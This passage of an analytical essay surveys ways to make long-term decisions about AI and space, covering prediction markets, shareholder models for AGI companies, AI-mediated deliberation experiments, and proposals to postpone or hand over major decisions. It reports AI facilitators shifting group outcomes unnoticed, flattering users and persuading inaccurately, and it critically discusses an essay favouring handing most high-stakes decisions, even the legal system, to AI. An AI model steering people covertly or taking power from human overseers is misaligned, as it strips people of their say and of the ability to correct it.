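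The market and the council agreed on two of their top five projects. The market's selection attracted about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst performer of all. Its forecasts were far too high. They totalled about $239 million for its five winners, which brought in roughly $31 million. The forecast for its favourite, Rocket Pool, was $59 million, but the project brought in nothing, apparently because people had misunderstood what the measure counted. A critic from the council's side complained that its members had seen little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect its usual information.

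This suggests that a crowd that risks nothing can rank projects about as well as a committee but is very bad at estimating amounts. We can't conclude much more, because only three picks on each side differed. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency group, runs similar markets with real money, but Coinlive reported that the average trade was only about $219. Weidener and Shilina (2025) simulated a market on past proposals at VitaDAO, which funds medical research, and found that it would have made the same choices as the voters. That is mildly encouraging, but it gives VitaDAO no reason to switch. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have also tried internal prediction markets, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), but every trial was small.

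### Goals for centuries

Hanson has recently become more ambitious. In *Futarchy Futurism* he imagines a world government that adopts futarchy and ties it to a few widely shared "sacred" goals, expressed as measurable long-term outcomes. He hopes this would stop a civilization from drifting into decline. His *Space Fund* applies a similar idea to a single goal. Donors would pay into a fund that reinvested its earnings for a long time, and anyone could pay a small fee to propose a way to spend all of it. The fund might measure success by the logarithm of the number of people living in space by a certain date. On that scale, going from 100 people to 1,000 counts as much as going from a million to ten million, so early settlements would matter a lot.

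The space fund is fairly harmless, because it spends only what people have given it. A world government that pursued one measure for centuries would be a form of lock-in, unless later generations could change the measure. If they could, long-term prices would partly reflect traders' guesses about what future politicians would count as welfare. The idea also has little support so far. Hanson reports in *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals* that people he polled rated it the least likely of 16 scenarios for dealing with cultural decline, though he still considers it the best policy a government could adopt soon.

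### Shares in an AGI company

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more familiar kind of market, which he calls open global investment. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments anywhere could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom thinks property law is more dependable than an institution invented in a hurry. The arrangement is also close to what already exists, so powerful people would have less reason to resist it.

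In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that had accepted rules on responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. If the company issued 900 million class A shares, 90 million class B and 10 million class C, class C would make up 1% of the shares but have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but the model does not guarantee this.

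Bostrom expects critics to object that most people own few shares or none, and asks them to compare the alternatives. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale of inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If the United States nationalized AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be 0.96, because about 96% of humanity would have no stake.

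Bostrom's model would include more people than a national project, but it could give a small elite more control. If Americans held equal stakes in a national project, the best-placed 1% of humanity would hold about 24% of the stakes. The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its shares. Governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, though the poorest countries could afford very few.

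Founders and early investors would also become enormously rich, perhaps as a reward for taking risks with everyone else's lives. Bostrom replies that they followed the rules of the time. He adds that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on gains above $1 trillion. He rules out taxes close to 100%, since they would amount to confiscation.

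Those limits on government conflict with Goldstein and Salib's defence of democracy, which relies partly on voters' power to seize a company that owned all the AI. Bostrom wants to make such a seizure as difficult as possible. The promise he proposes would protect a shareholder in Kenya from the US government, but it would also protect the founders from American voters. Foreign investors could lose everything if the promise failed. If it held, an elected government would have given up its strongest means of controlling the most powerful company in history.

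### Whether paying gives a right to decide

Market prices depend on how much money people have as well as how much they want something. Suppose a government auctions a star system. A billionaire bids $2 billion to fill it with copies of himself. A million people on ordinary incomes want to settle there and bid $1,000 each, $1 billion in total. The billionaire wins, although the others may be offering a far larger share of their wealth.

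Goldstein and Salib accept that greater wealth does not always bring greater welfare, and would use taxes and transfers to correct for this. Economic theory partly supports them, since a perfectly working market can reach any efficient outcome from the right starting distribution of wealth. But an institution other than the market has to choose that distribution, and the trades that follow are only as legitimate as that choice.

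The buyer and the seller both consent to each trade. Their consent is a good reason to respect the sale if they own what they exchange, but it doesn't bind a third person who never agreed that the seller owned a star. Future people can't bid, and neither can digital minds unless the law lets them hold money.

The auction would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if everyone began with an equal share of space to keep, pool or sell. Goldstein and Salib object that such finely divided ownership makes deals expensive and lets single owners hold out for a better price. But they also expect AI to make deals much cheaper, which would remove much of the difficulty. A more serious danger is that poor people would sell their shares before anyone knew what a galaxy was worth. A law could forbid sales for the first few decades, but a legislature or treaty would have to establish both the ban and the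 shares.

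## AI-assisted deliberation and decisions left to AI

The public ought to deliberate carefully before a legislature or treaty divides up space, but careful deliberation is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Experts, patients and advocates argued over the old formula through many rounds of consultation. The process took 20 years and produced a new formula that doctors and patient groups praised.

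AI might let many more people deliberate in much less time. In AI-assisted deliberation, AI systems summarize, mediate, inform or draft, while people decide. Some researchers would also let AI systems speak for people who are absent. Under the boldest proposals, AI would work out what humanity ought to want, or make most of the important decisions itself.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It uses two language models, and each question takes a group about 15 minutes:

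1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion.
2. One model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. The other model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and picks the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
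6. The system writes new drafts in response to the criticisms, and the members vote again.

A ranked vote can favour compromises that few people would put first. Suppose five people rank three drafts, which would lower the voting age, keep it at 18, or lower it for local elections only. Two people put lowering it first and keeping it last, and two others do the opposite. All four rank the local option second, and the fifth person ranks it first. The local option has the fewest first choices, but it beats each of the others three to two when compared head to head, so it wins.

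The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a fellow participant who had received some training and would earn a bonus for winning. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the machine's speed, since it took seconds rather than the several minutes humans needed.

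The groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups whose members all took the same side of a question rose from 23% to 39%. Reading one another's opinions without a mediator had no such effect. But any good mediator might have the same effect, because views converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won.

In 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the British population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements had caused such shifts. But the members heard from no experts, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on a mistake.

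Some critics doubt that deliberation should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organized around consensus. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025), the philosopher Reber complains of an "engineers' democracy" that offers better surveys instead of deliberation. That description fits the Habermas Machine fairly well, since its users never talk to one another.

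### Live facilitators

Later experiments put AI into live conversations, with mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide a real donation of $7,200 among charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Their main reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although in the transcripts, participation was about as unequal as before.

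The facilitators also changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. In a $1 trillion government budget, a shift of that size would move $55 billion without anyone noticing the facilitator's influence.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups decided correctly. They asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group shared and two that no one else saw. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool their facts to find the best one. The AI facilitator, which didn't know the answer, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement.

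Without AI, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 with a shared AI facilitator and 26 of 46 with a private one for each member. A group's choice counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and AI also made unanimous votes much more common, so some of this large improvement may have come from agreement rather than better judgement. Groups with private facilitators, for instance, did not reveal significantly more of the hidden facts about the best candidate than groups without AI.

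AI might also help people accept decisions they dislike. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 181 people. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and their views on policies such as the minimum wage. Some participants then explored a chart of the interviewees' predicted positions and listened to recordings of their experiences. Every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the chart considered the process more legitimate and had more respect for people who disagreed with them.

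An agreement is more likely to last if the losing side accepts it. But the experiment measured perceived legitimacy, and moving stories could make people accept an unfair decision as easily as a fair one.

People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. The effect was strongest among people sceptical of AI. An AI-run assembly on the future of AI could therefore lose many of the people most likely to oppose AI.

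### Scaling up without losing minorities

Language models can now read thousands of opinions at once, but nobody can easily check whether a summary of them is fair. Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could meet at 100 virtual tables of ten. A language model would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in batches of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

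Small losses would add up, however. Suppose each stage preserved 80% of the influence that a minority ought to have. After three stages, the minority would have about half of its proper influence. Including all of humanity would take ten stages, which would leave the minority with about 11%.

There is some evidence of such losses. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models on summarizing 1,000 opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI is changing people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who said they held minority views than at representing everyone else. The Habermas Machine did better in its groups of five. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in its first statements and 36% after revision. Letting participants criticize a draft seems to have helped, but it would be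 harder to let everyone do so in a group of thousands.

Another way to protect minorities is to produce several statements instead of one. Sara Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which uses AI to write a list of statements that represents a population proportionally. With 1,000 people and ten statements, each statement represents 100 people. If everyone in a group of 100 would rate some possible statement at 80 or more out of 100, the method guarantees that at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at 80 or more. The same holds for any other rating.

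The method builds the list by finding the statement that would get the strongest support from some group of 100, setting those people aside, and repeating the process with the remaining 900. A minority of 100 with a strong shared view can't be ignored completely, but a minority of 99 can. Even in the group of 100, only one person has to end up with a statement they like.

The proof assumes that the AI always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. Real models do neither, and Tessler and colleagues warn that the models' predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or another language. Somebody would also still have to choose from a fair list of ten opinions about who should own space.

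### Public input to AI constitutions

The public can also help decide how AI itself behaves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The two organizations turned the most widely supported suggestions into a constitution and trained a small model on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues reported that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and performed about as well on other tests.

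So public rules can work. But the participants were all Americans, the organizers decided how to turn their suggestions into training instructions, and Anthropic did not have to use the result in its products. The experiment also concerned a chatbot's behavior and values, a much smaller question than whom a superintelligence should obey. A government could make public input binding by requiring developers to train on an approved constitution, but it would need a way to verify that they did.

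### AI representatives

People using an AI mediator still have to read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion, proposes statements for the group and ranks everyone's proposals. Users can correct anything the agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

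Having AI agents deliberate for them could let people influence thousands of decisions they would never have time for. But when agents worked from their notes alone, their opinions resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic did. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, gave opinions that were just as similar.

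Low and colleagues had only 33 interview-based opinions for comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that when the agents lacked information about their users, they defaulted to a language model's usual opinions. A parliament of a billion such agents might therefore mostly count the same opinion many times, even if it looked like the largest vote in history.

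### Flattery, persuasion and whoever trains the model

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support AI-assisted deliberation but cite research showing that language models lean towards Western values and flatter their users, which can make extreme views more extreme. A flattering facilitator may be pleasant to work with, as participants in the charity experiment found theirs, but it would be bad at telling group members that they had overlooked something. If an AI representative flatters its user during an interview, it could also end up presenting a stronger opinion than the user had at the start.

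AI systems can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. So if an AI changes a group's mind, we can't infer that it had the better argument.

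Human facilitators have biases too, but those biases vary from person to person. Suppose 1,000 facilitators each push their groups by about five percentage points in random directions. Most of these errors cancel out, and the average across all groups is typically off by only about 0.16 points. If one AI model facilitates all 1,000 groups and pushes them all five points in the same direction, the average is off by the full five points. Whoever trained that model could influence every group at once, possibly without knowing it.

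Using models from several developers would help only if their biases differed, and the similarity among Habermolt's agents is a reason to doubt that they would. Showing people the AI's predictions about them, as Tessler and colleagues propose, would also help, because people could correct mistakes before the simulated vote. Enríquez and colleagues would keep AI out of formal decisions altogether. Their rule doesn't prevent steering, since people can base a formal decision on an AI's summary, but it ensures that someone can still reject the summary.

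### Coherent extrapolated volition

Even a fair discussion can lead to a bad decision if everyone in it shares the same mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a way round this problem. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown closer together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

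Yudkowsky explains the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You want the diamond and choose box A because you think it is there. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense you want box B, and a helpful machine would give you that one. He applies the same reasoning to values. Someone who supports a cruel law might oppose it if they understood what it did to people.

The proposal is attractive partly because it would not lock in present-day opinions or those of the programmers. It would take everyone into account, so rival groups would have less reason to fight over who built the machine. It also requires agreement before the system acts, which ought to restrain the system if humanity were deeply divided.

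There is a fact about which box holds the diamond, but there may be none about what a person would value after centuries of reflection. The answer could depend on which arguments they heard first, or on which parts of their character the machine allowed to change. Somebody would have to make those choices before the extrapolation began, and also decide whose wishes to include. A process that starts with humans alone might neglect animals and digital minds unless humans came to care about them. Nobody knows how to carry out such a calculation, and nobody could check the result by doing it themselves.

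Yudkowsky distinguished conclusions that people would accept after a short explanation from more "distant" ones that would take years of learning to appreciate, or that people today could not understand at all. A machine that acted only on the nearby conclusions would be much easier to trust, but it would correct fewer of our mistakes.

### Handing over most decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published by Forethought, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would study moral philosophy and change their values when they found good reasons to. Developers could train them to be more virtuous than evolution made us. They would also be more intelligent than people, and fast enough to make decisions during an intelligence explosion, when a human committee might not have time to.

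The essay compares three futures: one that follows the correct values, one that follows a compromise among reasonable values, and one that nobody steers. Bentham's Bulldog expects the third if humans stay in charge. He guesses that a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that an unsteered future would have less than 10% of the value of a compromise. If both guesses are right, the unsteered future would have less than 1% of the value of the best one.

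The argument depends heavily on these guesses. If they are right, a handover with a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of a worthless one would be more than five times as good, on average, as leaving people in charge. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend such a gamble. But if these numbers can justify it, consent counts for very little, and the numbers rest on one author's impression of how much people will care about morality in the future.

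The essay sets strict conditions for a handover. There should be strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in their preferences and intelligent enough for the decisions they are given. They should also have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. Before the handover, people would make important decisions with AI advice for a period, much as MacAskill wants the delegates at his convention to do.

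Philosophical skill may be the hardest of these to test. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, and wants it to hold some moral views that people do not. But a badly mistaken AI would hold such views, just as a wise one would. Philosophers could judge the quality of its arguments, but they disagree about many of the questions it would have to settle.

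To guard against a company or government building AI that serves its own interests, the essay suggests requiring the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion. This is a sensible protection against one dishonest developer, but a much weaker one against errors that all the models share. Models trained on similar text could agree for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

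Bentham's Bulldog also answers the objection that a handover would take away people's say. Most future minds will probably be digital, and human rule might deny nearly all of them a say, so one form of handover would consist of giving digital minds political rights. Humans could keep the solar system while AI directed the use of distant galaxies. Bentham's Bulldog notes that democracies already hand decisions to elected representatives, and compares human vetoes over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

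Giving humans the solar system is a more serious concession than it may sound, because most people care far more about Earth than about distant galaxies. But it still assigns nearly everything else by a rule most people never approved. The comparison with representatives leaves out that voters can dismiss their representatives in elections. The chess comparison relies on rules that determine who has won, whereas people who reject an AI's moral advice may be disputing what counts as winning.

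To guard against lock-in, the essay says that an early handover should be reversible through a legal process that would let humans take power back. Yet it also says that a full handover would require giving AI control of the legal system. Humans could then recover power only if the AI systems chose to obey the law, or if people kept some independent means of enforcing it.

### When people reject the verdict

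Goldstein and Salib pose a dilemma for anyone who wants a superintelligence to reflect on humanity's behalf. The superintelligence might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour and reach a conclusion that almost nobody accepts. If someone then forces society to obey, the arrangement is no longer liberal. If the AI is only allowed to publish its conclusion and argue for it like anyone else, it may fail to convince people, and little will change.

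Bentham's Bulldog similarly predicts that most people would probably ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously, since few people who decide that eating meat is wrong stop eating it. Goldstein and Salib see this as a limit on what AI reflection can legitimately achieve, while Bentham's Bulldog sees it as a reason not to leave the final decision to humans.

The dilemma is most serious for verdicts that are both surprising and hard to explain, but many useful verdicts would be neither. An AI might notice that two sides of a treaty negotiation want compatible things, or that a rule for dividing space would have an effect its authors missed. People could check such advice and adopt it willingly.

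Time could also ease the dilemma. Moral ideas that once seemed absurd, such as votes for women, won over majorities after generations of argument. A superintelligence could make its case patiently and let people test each step. But it might instead rely on its skill at persuasion, and the experiments on persuasive models show why the resulting agreement would be poor evidence. People's consent would be meaningful only if there were limits on how the AI could seek it and if critics with comparable AI help could argue the other side.

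Patience also works badly when a decision is urgent. If companies are about to launch probes towards other galaxies, an argument that takes fifty years to persuade people may come too late. A temporary ban on launches would be easier to justify than an imposed final division, because people could lift the ban once they had heard the arguments.

### Does being right give an AI authority?

One view is that people should obey an AI that has reached the correct answer, even if they reject that answer. Raz's account of authority supports this if obeying would help them do what they already have reason to do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that voting is valuable mainly for the decisions it produces. Nobody chooses which cancer treatments to develop by holding a referendum among people who know nothing about cancer. People also arguably have a reason to support a policy now if they would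 support it after enough reflection.

The argument is strongest when the people refusing are harming someone else. Slaveholders' refusal to consent was no objection to abolition. If a society were torturing billions of digital minds for entertainment, its citizens would not have a right to continue just because most of them enjoyed it.

The opposing view is that a correct answer gives people a reason to act on it but doesn't give anyone the right to force them to. A surgeon may know that an operation would save a patient's life and still have no right to perform it on a competent adult who refuses. Estlund's warning against assuming that experts should be bosses applies no matter how expert the AI becomes. People who disagree about values also have to live together after a decision, and if they all had a part in the procedure, the losers have a reason to comply without having to admit they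 were wrong.

This second view seems more persuasive for questions such as how to divide space, where many arrangements might be acceptable and people have a legitimate interest in choosing among them. Abolition is a better model for preventing severe cruelty, but the enslaved could say what was being done to them and demand their freedom. If a digital mind says it is suffering, nobody can yet tell whether it is.

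In practice, people would also dispute whether the AI was correct. A ruler who wanted to ignore the public could claim that a superintelligence had endorsed the plan, and people who couldn't understand the AI's verdicts would struggle to tell a false one from a true one. If correct verdicts were binding without consent, power would therefore go to whoever could declare a verdict correct.

### What would show that AI improves decisions

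Higher satisfaction or more agreement would not show that AI helps people decide wisely about the long run. The job-candidate experiment comes closer to testing this, because the researchers knew the right answer and the AI did not. A better version would report how often groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer as well as on the right one.

To study longer horizons, researchers could have successive groups govern a simulated country for 100 years, each ruling for a decade. The country's economy and environment would follow hidden rules, and some policies would bring early benefits followed by disaster. Researchers could randomly assign countries to have no help, a trained human facilitator, an AI facilitator, or an AI that made the decisions alone, and then compare how the inhabitants were doing at the end.

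In some of the countries, the researchers would secretly give the AI a bad goal. If groups with AI help did better with a sound AI but followed a bad one into disaster, the experiment would have measured their trust in the AI more than their judgement. It would also matter whether a later group noticed the problem and reversed the policy in time.

A simulation can test whether people foresee consequences, but its designers have to decide what counts as a good outcome, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to questions about values. Researchers could still assign similar groups to AI facilitators from different developers and see whether the groups reached similar conclusions. A year later, the researchers could show participants the strongest argument against their decision and ask whether they still supported it. If the conclusions depended on which company had trained the facilitator,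 no single company's model should draft a constitution that later generations couldn't amend.

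## Postponing the large decisions

If nobody can be sure that AI improves people's judgement, one response is to settle as little as possible for now. Several writers think no present institution, however fair, should choose a civilization's final goals, because thoughtful people have often been certain of terrible things. Aristotle cared deeply about ethics and was ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill uses this example to argue that people today are probably making equally serious moral mistakes, and should keep their options open until they find those mistakes.

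### The long reflection

In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) quoted in *What is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should proceed in three phases. It would first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then begin the long reflection, a safe period for working out its values before taking irreversible steps. It would wait until after this reflection to try to achieve its full potential, for instance by settling other stars.

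Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more. MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere a period of a million years. He thinks such delays are tiny compared with how long civilization could last. If it lasted a billion years, 10,000 years would be like seven hours in an 80-year life. But someone who is 70 today would be harmed by any delay in medicine and would gain nothing from a wiser division of the galaxies.

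In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill adds some conditions. Societies should differ from one another, and people should be fairly free to move between them, because migration gives some evidence of which societies are better to live in. International rules might also stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. Such rules could conflict with free movement, since the most attractive country might have to turn people away.

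More time might not be enough for people to decide well. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that people are bad at philosophy, overestimate their skill at it, fall for flattery and plausible arguments, and often use moral positions to compete for status. Ten thousand years of debate among such people could leave them more confident but no wiser. Dai's main reason for hope is that humanity has somehow made moral progress anyway, and might continue to if nobody gains the power to stop it permanently.

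Ord largely agreed in the discussion that followed *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He said that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society had brought dramatic moral improvements over thousands of years without a formal plan, and that he would be wary of imposing one now. But Ord wants to deal with the immediate dangers first, whereas Dai doubts that humanity can be safe until it has corrected most of its flaws, because overconfident people might end the process early.

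### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a broader idea he calls viatopia, an intermediate society well placed to steer itself towards a very good future. A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see the point of an education, and MacAskill thinks a society can likewise prepare for a future it can't yet describe. He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which has gone badly in the past, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but a viatopia might not need to last long if AI could speed up the thinking.

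The provisional list in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) begins with things that would help a society whatever its aims:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- enough coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

Such a society would also need to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision-making should help people achieve what they value, and it should be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

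One reader, David Mathers, noticed that the list leaves out the concentration of power. MacAskill addressed this in an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), where he favoured spreading power widely, partly because people with total power have less reason to question their own values. Mathers also asked why people who can't describe a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. They probably are better at describing most of the list, since peace and knowledge help with nearly any goal. Arranging for better arguments to win is harder because, as Dai pointed out, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

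Formally, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of getting the best feasible outcome for certain. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. MacAskill defines the best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile, so a well-informed observer today would give only one chance in 10,000 to anything better. If that outcome scores 100, a viatopia needs an expected value of at least 50. A society with a 60% chance of scoring 80 and a 40% chance of scoring 10 qualifies, with an expected value of 52. If the two chances were equal, its expected value would be 45, which is too low.

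Goldstein and Salib show why this threshold would be a bad target. Suppose a small group with good morals could attempt a coup that would end democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of succeeding and producing a society worth 50, while keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45. Counting failure as zero, the coup is worth only 10 on average, but it is the only option that could reach viatopia. Someone who cared only about crossing the threshold would therefore choose the coup, even though it would need at least a 90% chance of success to match the expected value of keeping markets and democracy.

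MacAskill can reply that the threshold describes a good position to be in, which doesn't imply that anyone should gamble on reaching it. He also counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome, so people who think a coup taints everything that follows can deny that one leads anywhere near the best future. Expected value alone is a weaker defense of democracy, because if the democratic path were worth only 15, a coup with a 40% chance of success would be worth more, at 20. To rule out such a coup, Goldstein and Salib would need to appeal to people's right to a say, or argue that plotters always overrate their own morals and chances.

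### When a few people have to act first

Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, expects that a small group may have to act before any worldwide institution is ready. If several projects are close to building AGI and any of them could cause a catastrophe, whoever first builds a safe AGI may need to use it to stop the others. He would prefer a competent international collaboration, but he doesn't see one.

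He argues that the group must still avoid imposing its own values, or those of its company or country. It shouldn't even impose the values of everyone alive today, for the same reason that it would have been a disaster if the Romans had fixed their morality for ever. An immediate worldwide vote on the whole future would make that mistake. Developers should use their power only to end the danger, and then pass the larger questions to a process that lets people's values keep developing.

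This is a demanding rule for developers, but it still leaves them to decide when the danger is over, which process is healthy enough to take charge, and when to hand over power. Soares is reassured that the safety researchers he knows want to avoid shaping the future to their own taste. He also expects that anyone who could solve such a hard technical problem would probably see why they should step back. But researchers don't necessarily control the companies and governments that employ them, and nobody else might be able to enforce the handover by the time it was due.

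### Expiry dates and temporary bans

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests adding reauthorization clauses to new laws and institutions, so that they lapse after, say, 20 years unless legislators vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted this for every law and constitution. He wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and proposed a limit of 19 years, roughly the time it then took for half of all living adults to die.

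Calendar time may be a poor basis for deciding when a law expires during an intelligence explosion, so Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers have done a certain amount of work. It recommends temporary rules especially on questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems, the use of space, and control of a project to build AGI.

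Governments could ban some claims in space or require international approval for them. These rules might apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also allow travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Few companies would fight this restriction today, because none is about to leave the solar system.

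### Review or routine renewal

An expiry date gives legislators a deadline for reconsidering a law, but they might keep the law without reconsidering it. After bombings in Birmingham in 1974, the British Parliament passed emergency terrorism powers within days and set them to lapse after six months. It renewed or replaced them for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law in 2000. In the United States, 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

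Other deadlines have had more effect. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of the two remaining Patriot Act powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and when that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the practice. Texas sets a date for abolishing most state agencies, usually about 12 years ahead, and a commission with its own staff reviews each agency before legislators vote on whether to keep it. Most agencies survive, but Texas has abolished or merged dozens since 1977.

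These are a few well-known cases, so we can't infer from them how often review is serious. They suggest that review benefits from staff whose job is to question the rule and from new information that embarrasses its defenders. Both would be harder to get if the institution under review controlled the most capable AI and could keep its records secret.

What happens if nobody acts also matters. Intelsat's members renegotiated on schedule, but the UN never held its review conference, and the old Charter stayed in force. If a temporary ban on claiming star systems lapses by default, the country with the best rockets can end it just by blocking renewal. But if a temporary grant of power continues until members agree on new terms, the country that benefits can keep it by stalling. It would be safer for special powers to end automatically and for bans on irreversible steps to continue until members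 vote to lift them.

### Holding the world still

A ban that continues by default could last too long. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that a civilization can't put off irreversible change for centuries without a very intrusive world government. Most such change comes from many small choices that add up over decades, as with the spread of cities or the decline of a religion. Stopping this drift would require control over how people live, not just over a few weapons, as stopping a nuclear war does. Hanson also expects people who grew up in a static world to see it as ideal. The reflection might never end if any small group could veto ending it.

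Economic growth makes the problem worse. At 3% a year, output grows about 370-fold in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib conclude that people could use a 200-year reflection to prepare for change of that size only if they prevented it from happening in the meantime. Even if output were allowed to double once in that time, growth would have to be held to about 0.35% a year.

Even a deliberate slowdown of AI might not leave much time. In their introduction to an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox describe a reversible slowdown in which the economy would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. At that growth rate, output would grow 370-fold in eight and a half years.

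Stopping growth could also damage the reflection. When the economy isn't growing, one group can become richer only if another becomes poorer, so people have more reason to use moral arguments to win disputes over money. They would also lose some of the tests that expose bad ideas, such as trying out a new business or way of living to see whether it works.

Ord replies in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that neither he nor MacAskill proposed stopping all change. Medicine, trade and most technology could continue, and people would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. This answers much of Hanson's objection, because inspectors could watch rocket launches and large data centres without supervising everyday life. Under this proposal, ordinary growth may still transform society and people's values during the reflection.

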